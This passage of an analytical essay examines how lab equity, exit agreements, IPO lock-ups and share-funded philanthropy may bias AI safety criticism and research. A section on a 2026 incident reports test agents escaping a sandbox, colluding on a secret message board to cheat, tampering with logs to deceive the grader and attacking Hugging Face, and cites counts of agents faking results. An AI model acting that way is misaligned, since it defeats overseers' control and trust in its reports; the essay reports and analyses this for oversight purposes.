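If she thinks that criticising the lab in public carries a 10 per cent risk of dismissal, her expected loss is $400,000. Even if her criticism lowered the share price by 1 per cent, she would lose only $80,000 from the fall. Each month she waits also brings her another $167,000 in shares, so she could put off a warning for a long time without ever deciding to suppress it.

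A new job might make up part of the loss. If a rival lab gave her $1 million a year in shares, leaving would cost her $2 million over the two years instead of $4 million. A non-profit evaluator has no shares to offer, so a worried employee would lose less money by moving to another lab than by becoming an outside critic.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024 OpenAI could threaten vested shares as well. That month Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. The agreement also forbade signers to mention that it existed, so they could not explain their silence. Vox later published company documents that also let OpenAI exclude former employees from share sales.

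Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, refused to sign. He had quit in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly around the time of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most tasks). Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* quoted him as saying he had given up equity so that he could criticise OpenAI later. He said the equity made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth, and the New York Times valued it at roughly $1.7 million.

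Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the provision and that it embarrassed him. Within days the company told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It also released them from the promise not to criticise it, except where the promise was mutual. Kokotajlo could therefore keep his shares, though he couldn't have known that when he refused to sign.

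OpenAI never cancelled anyone's shares, but the agreements may still have deterred criticism, because a threat can work without being carried out if people believe it. Nobody can count how much criticism they prevented. It is more encouraging that OpenAI dropped the terms within about a week of the first report, before any court or regulator had ordered it to. But the public learned of the terms only after someone had been willing to lose most of his wealth.

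### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 after four months. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he left with no shares because none vest until an employee has stayed for six months. He said he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He had posted on X that people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and the post had more than 115 million views by then.

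Nobody has published the size of Coxon's grant. If it was the same as the engineer's, he would have received $1 million in shares by staying two more months. Most people who wanted attention for a warning could have waited that long, so it is difficult to dismiss his warning as marketing. Mills notes that other researchers who resigned over safety had worked in the industry for years, and presumably left with vested stock.

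Coxon still has a financial interest in the industry because he owns shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. But his warning covered the whole industry and could have hurt those shares too. A more important limit is that, as he told Mills, he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared what the pressure to race would lead to. Giving up shares is good evidence that he believes this forecast, but it doesn't make the forecast more accurate.

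Some employees criticize their company while they still work there. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), replied in public that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. He said this even though he probably has a great deal of equity at stake. It may help that he is senior and hard to replace. A junior engineer would be taking a bigger risk.

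### What a stock-market listing changes

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. In principle, a listing gives a lab less power over its staff, because employees can sell vested shares on the open market without an invitation to a private sale.

This will take a while. Employees could sell 10 per cent of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35 per cent after the first quarterly results, according to Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. After that, most of them have to use a trading plan that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. American rules require at least 30 days between making such a plan and the first sale, and Anthropic is extending the wait to 60 days for many employees. The engineer with $4 million in vested shares could sell $400,000 on the first day, $1.4 million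 after the results, and the remaining $2.2 million only through a plan.

The stated purpose of these plans is to prevent insider trading. Companies usually impose them only on senior executives, and a wealth manager who advises Anthropic staff told Business Insider that extending them to other employees would let executives talk more openly inside the company. That could help internal critics by giving them more information. The plans also prevent an employee who decides to speak out from quickly selling her shares first, so she has to publish while she still holds most of them. If she knew something important that the market didn't, selling first would probably be illegal anyway.

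Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* describes a lock-up, an agreement not to sell shares for a set period, that covers former employees and consultants as well as current ones, so resigning doesn't get around it. Its dates apply to everyone in the same group. This is an improvement on OpenAI's 2024 terms, which would have let the company stop a particular critic from selling. The listing doesn't help with unvested shares, which are the larger worry for a recent recruit.

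A listing may also create pressure from colleagues. A 1 per cent fall in the share price reduces the combined value of Anthropic staff's holdings by about $2.3 billion, and all of them can now watch the price. But they would struggle to blame a critic for most of its movements. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reported that the shares opened at $111.50 and closed the following day at $88.30, a fall of 21 per cent during a general slump in technology shares.

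According to ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), pressure from outside investors to deliver profits will test Anthropic's promise to put humanity's benefit first. But those investors can't easily force the company to silence anyone, because the founders jointly control 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters and a separate trust elects most of the board.

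### Shares that become charitable money

The same shares may soon fund a large part of the world's charity. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organisations. Donated equity, meaning lab shares that someone gives or pledges to charity, can fund AI critics as easily as it can fund malaria nets.

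Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, which KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* values at $112 billion at the listing price. The pledges are voluntary and the founders can withdraw them, according to Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*. Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* reports that the founders can't sell most of their stock for a year after the listing.

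Anthropic's employees can also pledge shares to charity, and the company adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving staff and one for each pledged by newer staff. About half of employees take part, according to ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* relays TechCrunch's estimates that staff may have pledged about $23 billion and that the company may add $53 billion. Other shareholders bear the cost of the match. Weinberg's *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* reports that Anthropic listed it as a non-cash expense in the figures it showed to prospective investors.

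Anthropic announced its own fund last, in *Investing in the public benefit* (October 2026). It committed 5 per cent of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval. The board may add another 2 per cent of the company each time its value rises by 50 per cent above a baseline. Anthropic says the fund, the founders' pledges and the staff scheme together dedicate roughly 20 per cent of its shares to the public good.

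When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its non-profit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the new company, a stake then worth around $130 billion. The foundation promised $25 billion for health research and "AI resilience", its term for helping society withstand the risks of AI.

| Source of money | Approximate size | Who chooses the recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's founders | $112 billion at the listing price | Each founder |
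| Staff pledges | $23 billion | Each employee |
| Anthropic's match | $53 billion | The employee who made the pledge |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $80 billion at $95 a share | Anthropic, which owns the fund |
| OpenAI Foundation | $130 billion in October 2025 | The foundation's board, most of whose members also sit on OpenAI's |

All these totals depend on share prices and on people keeping their promises. On 24 November Anthropic was trading below its listing price.

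A critic would have most reason to worry about money from the Public Benefit Fund. The fund is a company wholly owned by Anthropic rather than an independent charity, and Anthropic says it chose this form for flexibility. The fund may not use its Anthropic shares for lobbying or political donations, and Reuters' Sultan and Shah reported that Anthropic would publish governance details in the coming months. Unless those rules give outsiders the final decision, the fund's grants will in effect come from Anthropic. The OpenAI Foundation is hardly more distant from its lab, since it holds shares in OpenAI and appoints the company's board.

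The staff scheme gives Anthropic much less control, because thousands of people choose the recipients and the company matches their donations. Someone who wants the labs to stop building more powerful models would not get a grant from a company committee, but she might find a few sympathetic donors among the employees who signed the July letter. Donated equity could therefore pay for harsher criticism than the labs would fund themselves. But employees mostly joined because they think it is better for their company to be at the frontier than to leave the field to others. They will tend to give to groups that agree, which is industrial selection by donors instead of by a company.

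### How much reaches safety groups

Neither lab has said how much of this wealth will go to people who check or criticise AI companies, and the founders have not named any recipients. The Public Benefit Fund's main example is the effect of AI on jobs, on which Anthropic had already promised to spend $200 million. The company says its safety research will mostly stay in-house. The OpenAI Foundation's early $40.5 million round of grants went mostly to groups outside AI safety. But TechCrunch's interviews suggest that a good deal of the staff money will go to AI safety research and to groups linked with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where donations do the most good. The movement has many supporters at Anthropic.

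A small share of this money would greatly increase funding for AI safety. The newsletter writer itbb estimates in *Who Funds the Watchdogs* that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has directed about $336 million to AI safety since 2017, or 30 to 40 per cent of all tracked funding. (The essay elsewhere gives the same figure as Coefficient's total for all causes, which must be a mistake, because KSL puts that total above $8 billion.) One per cent of the $156 billion from Anthropic's fund, its staff and its match would be $1.56 billion, more than four times what Coefficient has directed to AI safety since 2017.

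Safety groups already depend on very few donors. Redwood Research, which helped METR investigate the Hugging Face attack, reported revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024, and kept working by spending its reserves. Its tax filing doesn't show which donors stopped or why, and the timing of a single large grant could explain much of the drop. The founder of Coordinal Research, a small safety organisation whose request for $1 million Coefficient rejected, described a field with "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them". He has an obvious grievance, but one donor does supply a third of the field's money, which gives that donor's preferences a lot of weight.

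When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, AI safety groups lost about $32 million a year in grants, by itbb's estimate, because their donor's wealth was in one company. A crash in AI shares could reduce funding for many more groups, including those that had predicted trouble.

### The dispute over METR

METR is the hardest case for the theory that shares can compromise an evaluator, because it has tried to avoid such dependence. It refuses the labs' money, though it accepts free use of their models, and says it wants "broad and independent funders". Its predecessor received about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022, and METR reports that its current donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts and several foundations outside the usual circle of funders. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* reports that METR announced $71 million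 of new commitments in six months. Protos annualizes this to $142 million, but donors often spread a commitment over several years, so METR's annual income may be much lower.

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, was an early investor in Anthropic. In a post on X that drew nearly 5 million views, the Substack writer Kevin Bass alleges that Moskovitz's Anthropic equity helps fund Coefficient Giving and the Good Ventures Foundation, which in turn support METR, and that METR's reviews of Anthropic are suspiciously positive. He also says that the equity pays for the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, and that its alarming stories about AI raise Anthropic's value. He wants Congress to investigate. Protos reported the claims without checking them.

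Parts of this are well documented. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, did invest, and they moved their stake into a non-profit in early 2025. Their foundation, Good Ventures, is Coefficient's main funder. Coefficient's public records list $3.7 million in grants to Tarbell, which says that Coefficient supplied most of its funding as of 2025 and that donors have no control over its reporting. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the organisation that became Coefficient, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and has worked at Anthropic since January 2025. The essay by itbb found no evidence that he had influenced Coefficient's grants since then, but it also found no mechanism that would prevent him from doing so.

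Neither Protos nor itbb identifies the most important link, a payment to METR from the non-profit that holds the Anthropic shares. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient, replied that the shares did not go to Coefficient. Moskovitz wrote, "Our Anthropic shares are entirely in our foundation — no personal benefit." Neither reply makes clear where the shares are. A spokesperson for Moskovitz and Tuna told the New York Times only that an undisclosed non-profit holds the stake. Good Ventures' latest available tax filing, which reports $10.1 billion in assets, does not mention Anthropic, but it groups private investments into general categories. The couple could end much of the argument by naming the non-profit and publishing its grants.

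Bass's claim about the reviews fits poorly with METR's record. METR has publicly criticised both Anthropic's February risk report and the wording of its August one. An evaluator trying to prop up Anthropic's share price could easily have said less.

The size of the stake is uncertain too. Forbes put an upper limit of 0.8 per cent on it. At the $965 billion valuation of May 2026, a stake that large would be worth $7.7 billion, and a 10 per cent fall in Anthropic's value would cost the non-profit about $770 million. But in November 2025 Forbes had valued the holding at $500 million, which was less than 0.3 per cent of the $183 billion at which investors had valued Anthropic two months earlier. With a stake of that size, the same fall from the May 2026 valuation would cost about $260 million.

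Either sum is large, but the non-profit would lose it, not METR. Suppose the non-profit did pay METR $10 million a year, and a damning report from METR reduced the value of the non-profit's shares by 10 per cent. If the non-profit then cut all its grants in proportion, METR would lose $1 million a year. METR would lose the full $10 million only if the non-profit stopped its grant in response. So the share price by itself gives METR little reason to soften its findings. A donor who dislikes a finding would be a far greater danger, and any evaluator with a dominant donor faces that danger, whatever the donor owns.

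Moskovitz's answer that he gains nothing personally is a good reply to the charge of greed, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest. A philanthropist who plans to spend the money on malaria or animal welfare may want the shares to rise at least as much as an ordinary investor, and feel more comfortable wanting that.

SaferAI, which scores AI companies on their safety practices, has a closer documented tie to a shareholder than METR does. According to itbb, its main funder is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021 and observes its board meetings. An Anthropic researcher sits on SaferAI's advisory board and comments on the method behind the ratings. Anthropic consistently ranks first, but SaferAI has lowered its score three times, from 2.2 to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5, which is some evidence against favoritism. Anthropic may be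 the best of a poor group, and the ratings alone can't show whether a scorer with other funders would have been harsher.

### A charity that owned a drug company

The Wellcome Trust, a British charity that funds medical research, once depended on a single company far more than any AI safety donor does. Henry Wellcome died in 1936 and left the trust all the shares in the large drug business he had built. The trust was the company's only owner for the next fifty years and paid for its grants with the company's drug profits.

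The conflict was clearest in 1993, when early results came out from Concorde, a trial run by British and French public research bodies. It tested whether the company's HIV drug, AZT, helped infected people who had no symptoms yet. The results showed no lasting benefit from starting the drug early, and the company's shares fell. The trust, Britain's biggest medical research charity, still owned about 40 per cent of the company, so honest research had made it poorer. Concorde's scientists had public money and did not need the trust's approval to publish. Many groups that evaluate frontier labs have no public funder of that size.

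By then the trust had begun to sell its shares. It floated about a quarter of the company on the stock market in 1986, sold more in 1992, and gave up the rest when Glaxo took the company over in 1995. It sold mainly because relying on one drug company was financially risky for a charity. Over those nine years, the sales also removed most of its financial interest in whether the company's drugs looked good.

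Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund can receive more shares if the company's share price rises. If the price rises by 50 per cent and the board adds the extra shares, the fund's stake will grow from 5 to 7 per cent of the company, and its holding will be worth 2.1 times what it was. Anyone hoping for a grant from the fund will therefore have a stronger interest in Anthropic's success than an ordinary shareholder has. The OpenAI Foundation also has a right to more shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years.

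The non-profit that holds Moskovitz's and Tuna's shares could follow the trust's example sooner. Gulf News reports that investors with less than 0.5 per cent of Anthropic can start selling on 15 December 2026. The non-profit could start then if its stake is nearer 0.3 per cent than 0.8. Outsiders may not find out whether it has sold any shares while its name remains secret.

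## Harms that are mostly predicted, and how bias can be measured

The Concorde trial settled an argument about AZT because doctors could count how many patients fell ill or died. Nobody can run a similar trial to test whether advanced AI will cause a catastrophe. If researchers funded by a lab and researchers funded by a worried philanthropist disagree about the risk, nobody can tell which group is wrong by counting past AI catastrophes, because there are none to count.

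### What counting the dead made possible

In 1951 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill asked British doctors how much they smoked, then tracked deaths among the roughly 40,000 who replied. By 1954 the early deaths suggested that lung cancer rose with the amount smoked. Cigarette companies kept paying for research that cast doubt on the link, but anyone could compare that research with the death certificates. Drug companies' research can also be checked against what happens to patients. Merck had designed trials that made rofecoxib look good, but it withdrew the drug in 2004 after one of its own trials found about twice as many heart attacks and strokes among patients taking it as among those on a placebo.

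A forecast of catastrophe gives people much less to check. Suppose a researcher paid by a lab puts the chance of an AI catastrophe in the next ten years at 1 per cent, and an independent researcher puts it at 10 per cent. Ten years pass and nothing terrible happens. The lab's researcher thought this 99 per cent likely, but the independent one also thought it 90 per cent likely. A reader who began by giving each of them an even chance of being right should now give the lab's researcher

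0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.90) = 52 per cent.

After ten years without a catastrophe, the reader's estimate has changed by two percentage points. A catastrophe would change it much more, to 91 per cent in favour of the independent researcher, but by then the answer would be of little use.

### Where bias can enter

Without outcomes to count, readers have to judge the steps that led to a conclusion. A sponsor can influence every step without anyone inventing a result.

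Researchers have to choose which danger to study. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes "industrial distraction", in which companies pay for real and sometimes important research that points to a cause other than their product. Coca-Cola funded work on the link between obesity and lack of exercise. Facebook produced a study arguing that users did more than its algorithm to cause polarisation. Frontier labs have a similar choice about which dangers to fund research on. Criminal misuse of a model is a real danger that a lab can reduce with filters, whereas research on whether the lab is building models too fast to control them could lead to a much more expensive remedy.

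The same danger can also look large or small depending on the test. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned, notes that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists. The model earned that score on written questions, which can't show whether a beginner with its help could do the work in a laboratory. A funder who wanted reassurance might pay for a short laboratory trial, while one who wanted alarm might pay for another written exam, and both could publish honest results.

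Someone must then decide how strong a result has to be before it counts. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues compare two kinds of research on Facebook by its parent company, Meta. In a study of the platform's benefits for well-being, Meta accepted results with a p-value below 0.1. (A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real effect.) In joint research with outsiders on the 2020 American election, leaving the platform was associated with a 2.6 per cent reduction in votes for Donald Trump, with a p-value of 0.015. The researchers then corrected for having made many comparisons, which raised the p-value to 0.076, and judged the result not significant. Such corrections are good practice, but the corrected result would still have met the standard Meta used in its well-being study.

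Frontier labs mostly set their own thresholds for danger and run the tests that show whether a model has crossed them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives Google DeepMind's framework 10 per cent for having outsiders repeat its evaluations, because the company says only that it "may use" external evaluators if it needs them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that a company's wish to release a model can affect its judgement of how much precaution is enough, and that its staff may share the same blind spots.

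A forecast combines several judgements, so small biases in them multiply. Suppose a catastrophe requires four steps in turn: a model becomes capable enough, it pursues the wrong goal, its safeguards fail, and nobody stops it in time. A forecaster must estimate the chance of each step, assuming the earlier ones have happened.

| Chance given to each step | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 40% | 2.6% |
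| 50% | 6.3% |
| 60% | 13.0% |

Nobody could prove that 40 or 60 per cent was unreasonable for any single step, yet the highest forecast is five times the lowest.

The bias can be towards alarm as easily as towards reassurance. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) reports a cynical view that AI executives overstate the dangers so that regulators will rely on them for guidance. Non-profits that exist to prevent a catastrophe also have a reason to expect one, since donors might lose interest in a small risk.

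A lab's cautious decisions are no easier for outsiders to check than its reassuring ones. In April 2025 OpenAI predicted that its models would soon be able to give beginners meaningful help in creating known biological threats, which was its threshold for high risk. Three months later it treated a new product, ChatGPT Agent, as having crossed that threshold, though it said it had no definitive evidence of this. The caution was probably prudent, but outsiders largely had to trust OpenAI's judgment, because OpenAI had made the forecast, set the threshold and decided that the product should count as having reached it.

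### Older harms were predictions too

The older industries' critics also started without a settled count of the harm. When the cigarette makers published their advertisement in 1954, the case against smoking relied on mouse experiments and a few years of statistics. Later in the decade, Ronald Fisher, one of the founders of modern statistics, argued that the same genes might lead people both to smoke and to get lung cancer. He was also a paid consultant to the tobacco industry. Readers at the time could not easily have told whether the payments had biased him or he was just stubborn.

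Climate change is a closer precedent for AI, because scientists predicted the damage before they could detect it. In the late 1970s, Exxon's scientists forecast carbon emissions and the rise in global temperature, and Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues call their predictions remarkably accurate. Anyone can now compare such forecasts with measured temperatures to see whose model was better, without waiting for the worst consequences of warming. AI forecasts can be checked in the same way if they predict smaller effects that should appear before the worst harms.

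*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* follows an international panel of experts in listing AI harms for which there is already clear evidence, including scams, sexual images made without consent, biased or false output and violations of privacy. The panel found unclear but growing evidence for large-scale job losses, AI-assisted hacking and biological attacks, and loss of control over AI systems. The report came out in June 2025, and a year later the evidence on hacking and loss of control had become much stronger.

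### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It ran them as agents in a sandbox, with some safeguards switched off so that the results would reflect their full ability. The agents escaped the sandbox, broke into OpenAI's own research systems and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI wrote that these actions were unintended and resulted from the models' attempts to solve the test.

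*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by the METR and Redwood investigators Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), covers the period from 26 June to 13 July. Greenblatt (2026) summarises the findings. Around 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat. Within four hours they developed a cheat that worked throughout the test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept it, partly by trying to tamper with logs. This led to the attack on Hugging Face, which 700 agents joined.

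The attack most directly supports the prediction that AI hacking would be dangerous, since the agents broke into a real company. It also supports part of the prediction about loss of control. The agents escaped containment, cooperated in ways nobody had approved and tried to deceive the program grading them. The attack does not show that they wanted power for its own sake or would have resisted being shut down. It provides no evidence about biological weapons or jobs, and it falls far short of human extinction.

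Experts still disagree about what to call the attack. *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, who said the agent had "not gone rogue" but had cheated at a task it was given. He said this in July, a month before the investigators reported how many agents were involved. One of those investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

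Woodward is probably right about the motive, and Greenblatt's summary supports him. But this isn't very reassuring, because many forecasts of catastrophe involve a system that pursues the goal people gave it in ways they would never have allowed. The researchers who spoke to Axios for *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) expected that better security alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents became more capable.

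According to The Decoder, METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. People outside the labs can't yet turn this early count of harms, or at least near misses, into a rate, because they don't know how many times agents ran without trouble or how many incidents went unreported. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones.

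### Whether to wait for proof

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophes from advanced AI models. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that there was little scientific evidence of such harm. Newsom vetoed the bill and said that regulation had to rest on empirical evidence. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, opposed any new kind of rule until people understood AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds beyond that of existing computer systems. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, of Princeton, went further and wrote that estimates of the risk from AGI are not meaningful, because there is no past data to calibrate them.

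Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, quote all of these people and argue that too high a standard of proof favours industry. They think the existing evidence is skewed, though they do not object to evidence itself. Companies can withhold what they learn. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened some users in February 2023. Researchers also tend to study what they can measure, so they catch a model's openly racist remarks more easily than its subtler associations. And a clean record is weak evidence against a rare disaster. The space shuttle Challenger had launched successfully nine times before it exploded. A government that insists on proof will therefore wait longest for evidence of harms that companies can hide or that have not happened yet.

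Industries have benefited from such delays before. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, wrote that a demand for scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay". Casper and colleagues quote a doctor who told Congress in 1965 to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and a 1990 paper in which Fred Singer called climate science too uncertain to justify drastic action. They print both beside a passage from Lofgren's letter, with the subjects blanked out, and invite readers to guess which is which.

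The quotations sound alike, but Casper and colleagues' historical examples (tobacco, acid rain, ozone depletion and climate change) are all dangers that turned out to be real. A fair test would include false alarms, such as saccharin. In 1977, after experiments on rats, Congress required a cancer warning on saccharin over the objections of the companies that made and used it. The companies had a financial interest in asking for better evidence, but they were right. Congress dropped the warning in 2000, after research showed that the rats' tumours came from a process that does not occur in people.

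Casper and colleagues also accuse some of their opponents of hiding a conflict of interest. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), 17 researchers wrote that policymakers should demand strong evidence of risk before adopting highly committal policies. Five of them had company ties that the article didn't disclose. One was Meta's vice-president for AI research, and the others had co-founded technology firms. The article later gained a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but it didn't name them. Readers should have been told about these ties, though they don't make the argument wrong.

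*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* contains the best reply to Casper and colleagues. Fei-Fei Li, one of the five researchers with undisclosed ties, helped lead it. The report counts theory, simulation and historical comparison as evidence, and points out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do great harm. It also acknowledges that rules made too early, on thin evidence, may turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary. The possible bias towards alarm strengthens this reply, because if a leading lab can gain from overstating a danger, a demand for evidence protects the public from that lab as well as from its critics.

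The two sides agree on more than their rhetoric suggests. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation and requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. Casper and colleagues concede that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to hurry with process rules, such as registering models and reporting incidents, because those rules produce the missing evidence. The California report also favours disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. The two sides still disagree about when a government may stop a company from building or releasing a model. If the most worried forecasters are right, process rules will not settle that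 disagreement in time.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, extracted the sources cited in 2,664 public comments on 40 American federal proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups did. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources. This counts against the claim that companies capture regulators by flooding them with their own evidence, but citations are a poor measure of influence. Earlier research on American rulemaking found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. Companies can also reach lawmakers in other ways, as Anthropic did when it privately showed its draft bill to members of Congress.

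### What researchers have measured

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) is the study of funding and topics that comes closest to AI safety. It draws on generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025 by authors at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. With help from OpenAI's o3-mini model, the researchers identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 383 from the companies and 795 from the universities. They sorted these by subject and searched the titles and abstracts for words linked to risky uses.

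The companies' research increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release, while only academics were still paying attention to ethics and bias. Just 4 per cent of company papers dealt with high-stakes matters that arise once people use the models, such as medical and financial advice, persuasion, misinformation and copyright. Strauss and colleagues call this severe neglect and attribute it partly to commercial incentives, since such research could expose a company to lawsuits. (One of them, Tim O'Reilly, founded a publishing company, which has its own interest in copyright.)

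But the universities' figure was only 6 per cent. If both percentages refer to the safety papers, they amount to about 15 company papers and 48 university papers, and the difference between the percentages could easily be due to chance. Academics may neglect these subjects because the companies control the data on how people use the models. The companies devoted a somewhat larger share of their generative AI papers to safety than the universities did. Someone who mainly fears losing control of AI would also want labs to work on alignment. The study is better evidence that nearly everyone neglects harms from products in use than that the labs avoid inconvenient subjects. It also covers only published work, so it would miss a project that a lab had stopped.

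Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) counted industry ties across a larger field in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, which examined 58,687 papers on natural language processing, the branch of AI that produced chatbots. They used name patterns to sort authors' affiliations and found at least one industry author on 27.65 per cent of the papers, and on more than a third of those from 2024. The share was 35 per cent at EMNLP, a leading conference, and 18 per cent at workshops. They count every industry affiliation as a conflict of interest, whatever the paper says. They don't count grants, so an academic whose laboratory ran entirely on Google's money would appear to have no conflict.

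Industry-funded AI papers are also more likely to be highly cited. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) covers about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. From 2018 to 2022, 12 per cent of industry-funded papers became highly cited, compared with 4 per cent of papers with other funding and 2 per cent of those with none. Industry-funded papers also increasingly cited one another. Industrial selection would produce this pattern, but so would companies backing the strongest researchers or giving them more computing power.

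The best evidence on hidden ties comes from social media research, where outsiders also depend on companies for data. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, studied 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They searched public records for authors who had worked for, collaborated with or taken money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft within the period covered by each journal's disclosure rules. They found such ties for 49 per cent of the papers, but a reader could have identified a tie from the paper itself in only 20 per cent. Of the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42 per cent had at least one author with a tie.

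The 49 per cent figure overstates how much of the field the companies had reached, because it counts a paper if even one author had a tie. Only 21 per cent of authors did. If ties were spread at random, a paper with three authors would have a 1 − 0.79³ = 51 per cent chance of including at least one author with a tie. The ties were highly concentrated, with a tenth of authors accounting for 79 per cent of the years of industry support. But public records missed a lot of funding. When Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues checked the CVs of academics who had edited the papers, only 14 per cent of the years of company funding appeared in the public data.

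Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues also found that papers with industry ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation and rare in research on how the platforms themselves work. Much of the research on sharing tests how users respond to false headlines. One would expect this pattern if companies preferred to fund research that blamed users, but Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues say they can't show definitively that the money changed what anyone studied. Researchers who distrust the platforms may have refused it.

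In interviews for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), some experts on AI safety and ethics doubted the neutrality of industry research, but the interviews can't show whether those experts are right. No published study appears to have tested whether lab money changes the conclusions of AI safety research. The studies above record who wrote and paid for papers, what the papers were about and how often they were cited. None compares the answers that researchers with and without industry ties gave to the same safety question.

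### How a study could find a funding effect

A study of AI safety conclusions would need to cover questions on which the labs have something to lose. Researchers could collect papers and reports that take a position on whether current safeguards are good enough to release a model, whether known methods could control a much more capable one, or whether development should slow down. Assistants would remove the names, affiliations and acknowledgements, and two assessors would classify each conclusion without knowing who had funded the work. Barnes and Bero took a similar precaution in their study of passive smoking.

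Other researchers would record each author's ties. A checklist accompanying *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) covers funding, free computing or access to models, past and present jobs, shares, and relatives who work for companies with an interest in language models. The study should also record money from donors worried about catastrophe, or it would detect only bias towards reassurance.

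Such a comparison would need about 130 papers in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap as large as the one Cochrane found for drug trials, where conclusions were favourable 60 per cent of the time in one group and 76 per cent in the other. If the gap were half as large, it would need about 560 in each. Strauss and colleagues found only 383 company papers on safety in more than five years, and many of those probably take no position on such questions.

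Lab employees also know things that outsiders don't. If they are less worried than academics, their salaries may have influenced them, or they may have seen reassuring evidence. The study could separate the two explanations by comparing four groups.

| | Sees internal models or records | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Paid by a lab | Safety staff | Academics with lab grants |
| Not paid by a lab | METR | Academics without lab grants |

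If METR's staff reached the same conclusions as the labs' safety staff, and both groups disagreed with academics, access would be the more likely explanation for the disagreement. If academics with lab grants were more reassuring than academics without them, the cause would more likely be money or the labs' choice of whom to fund.

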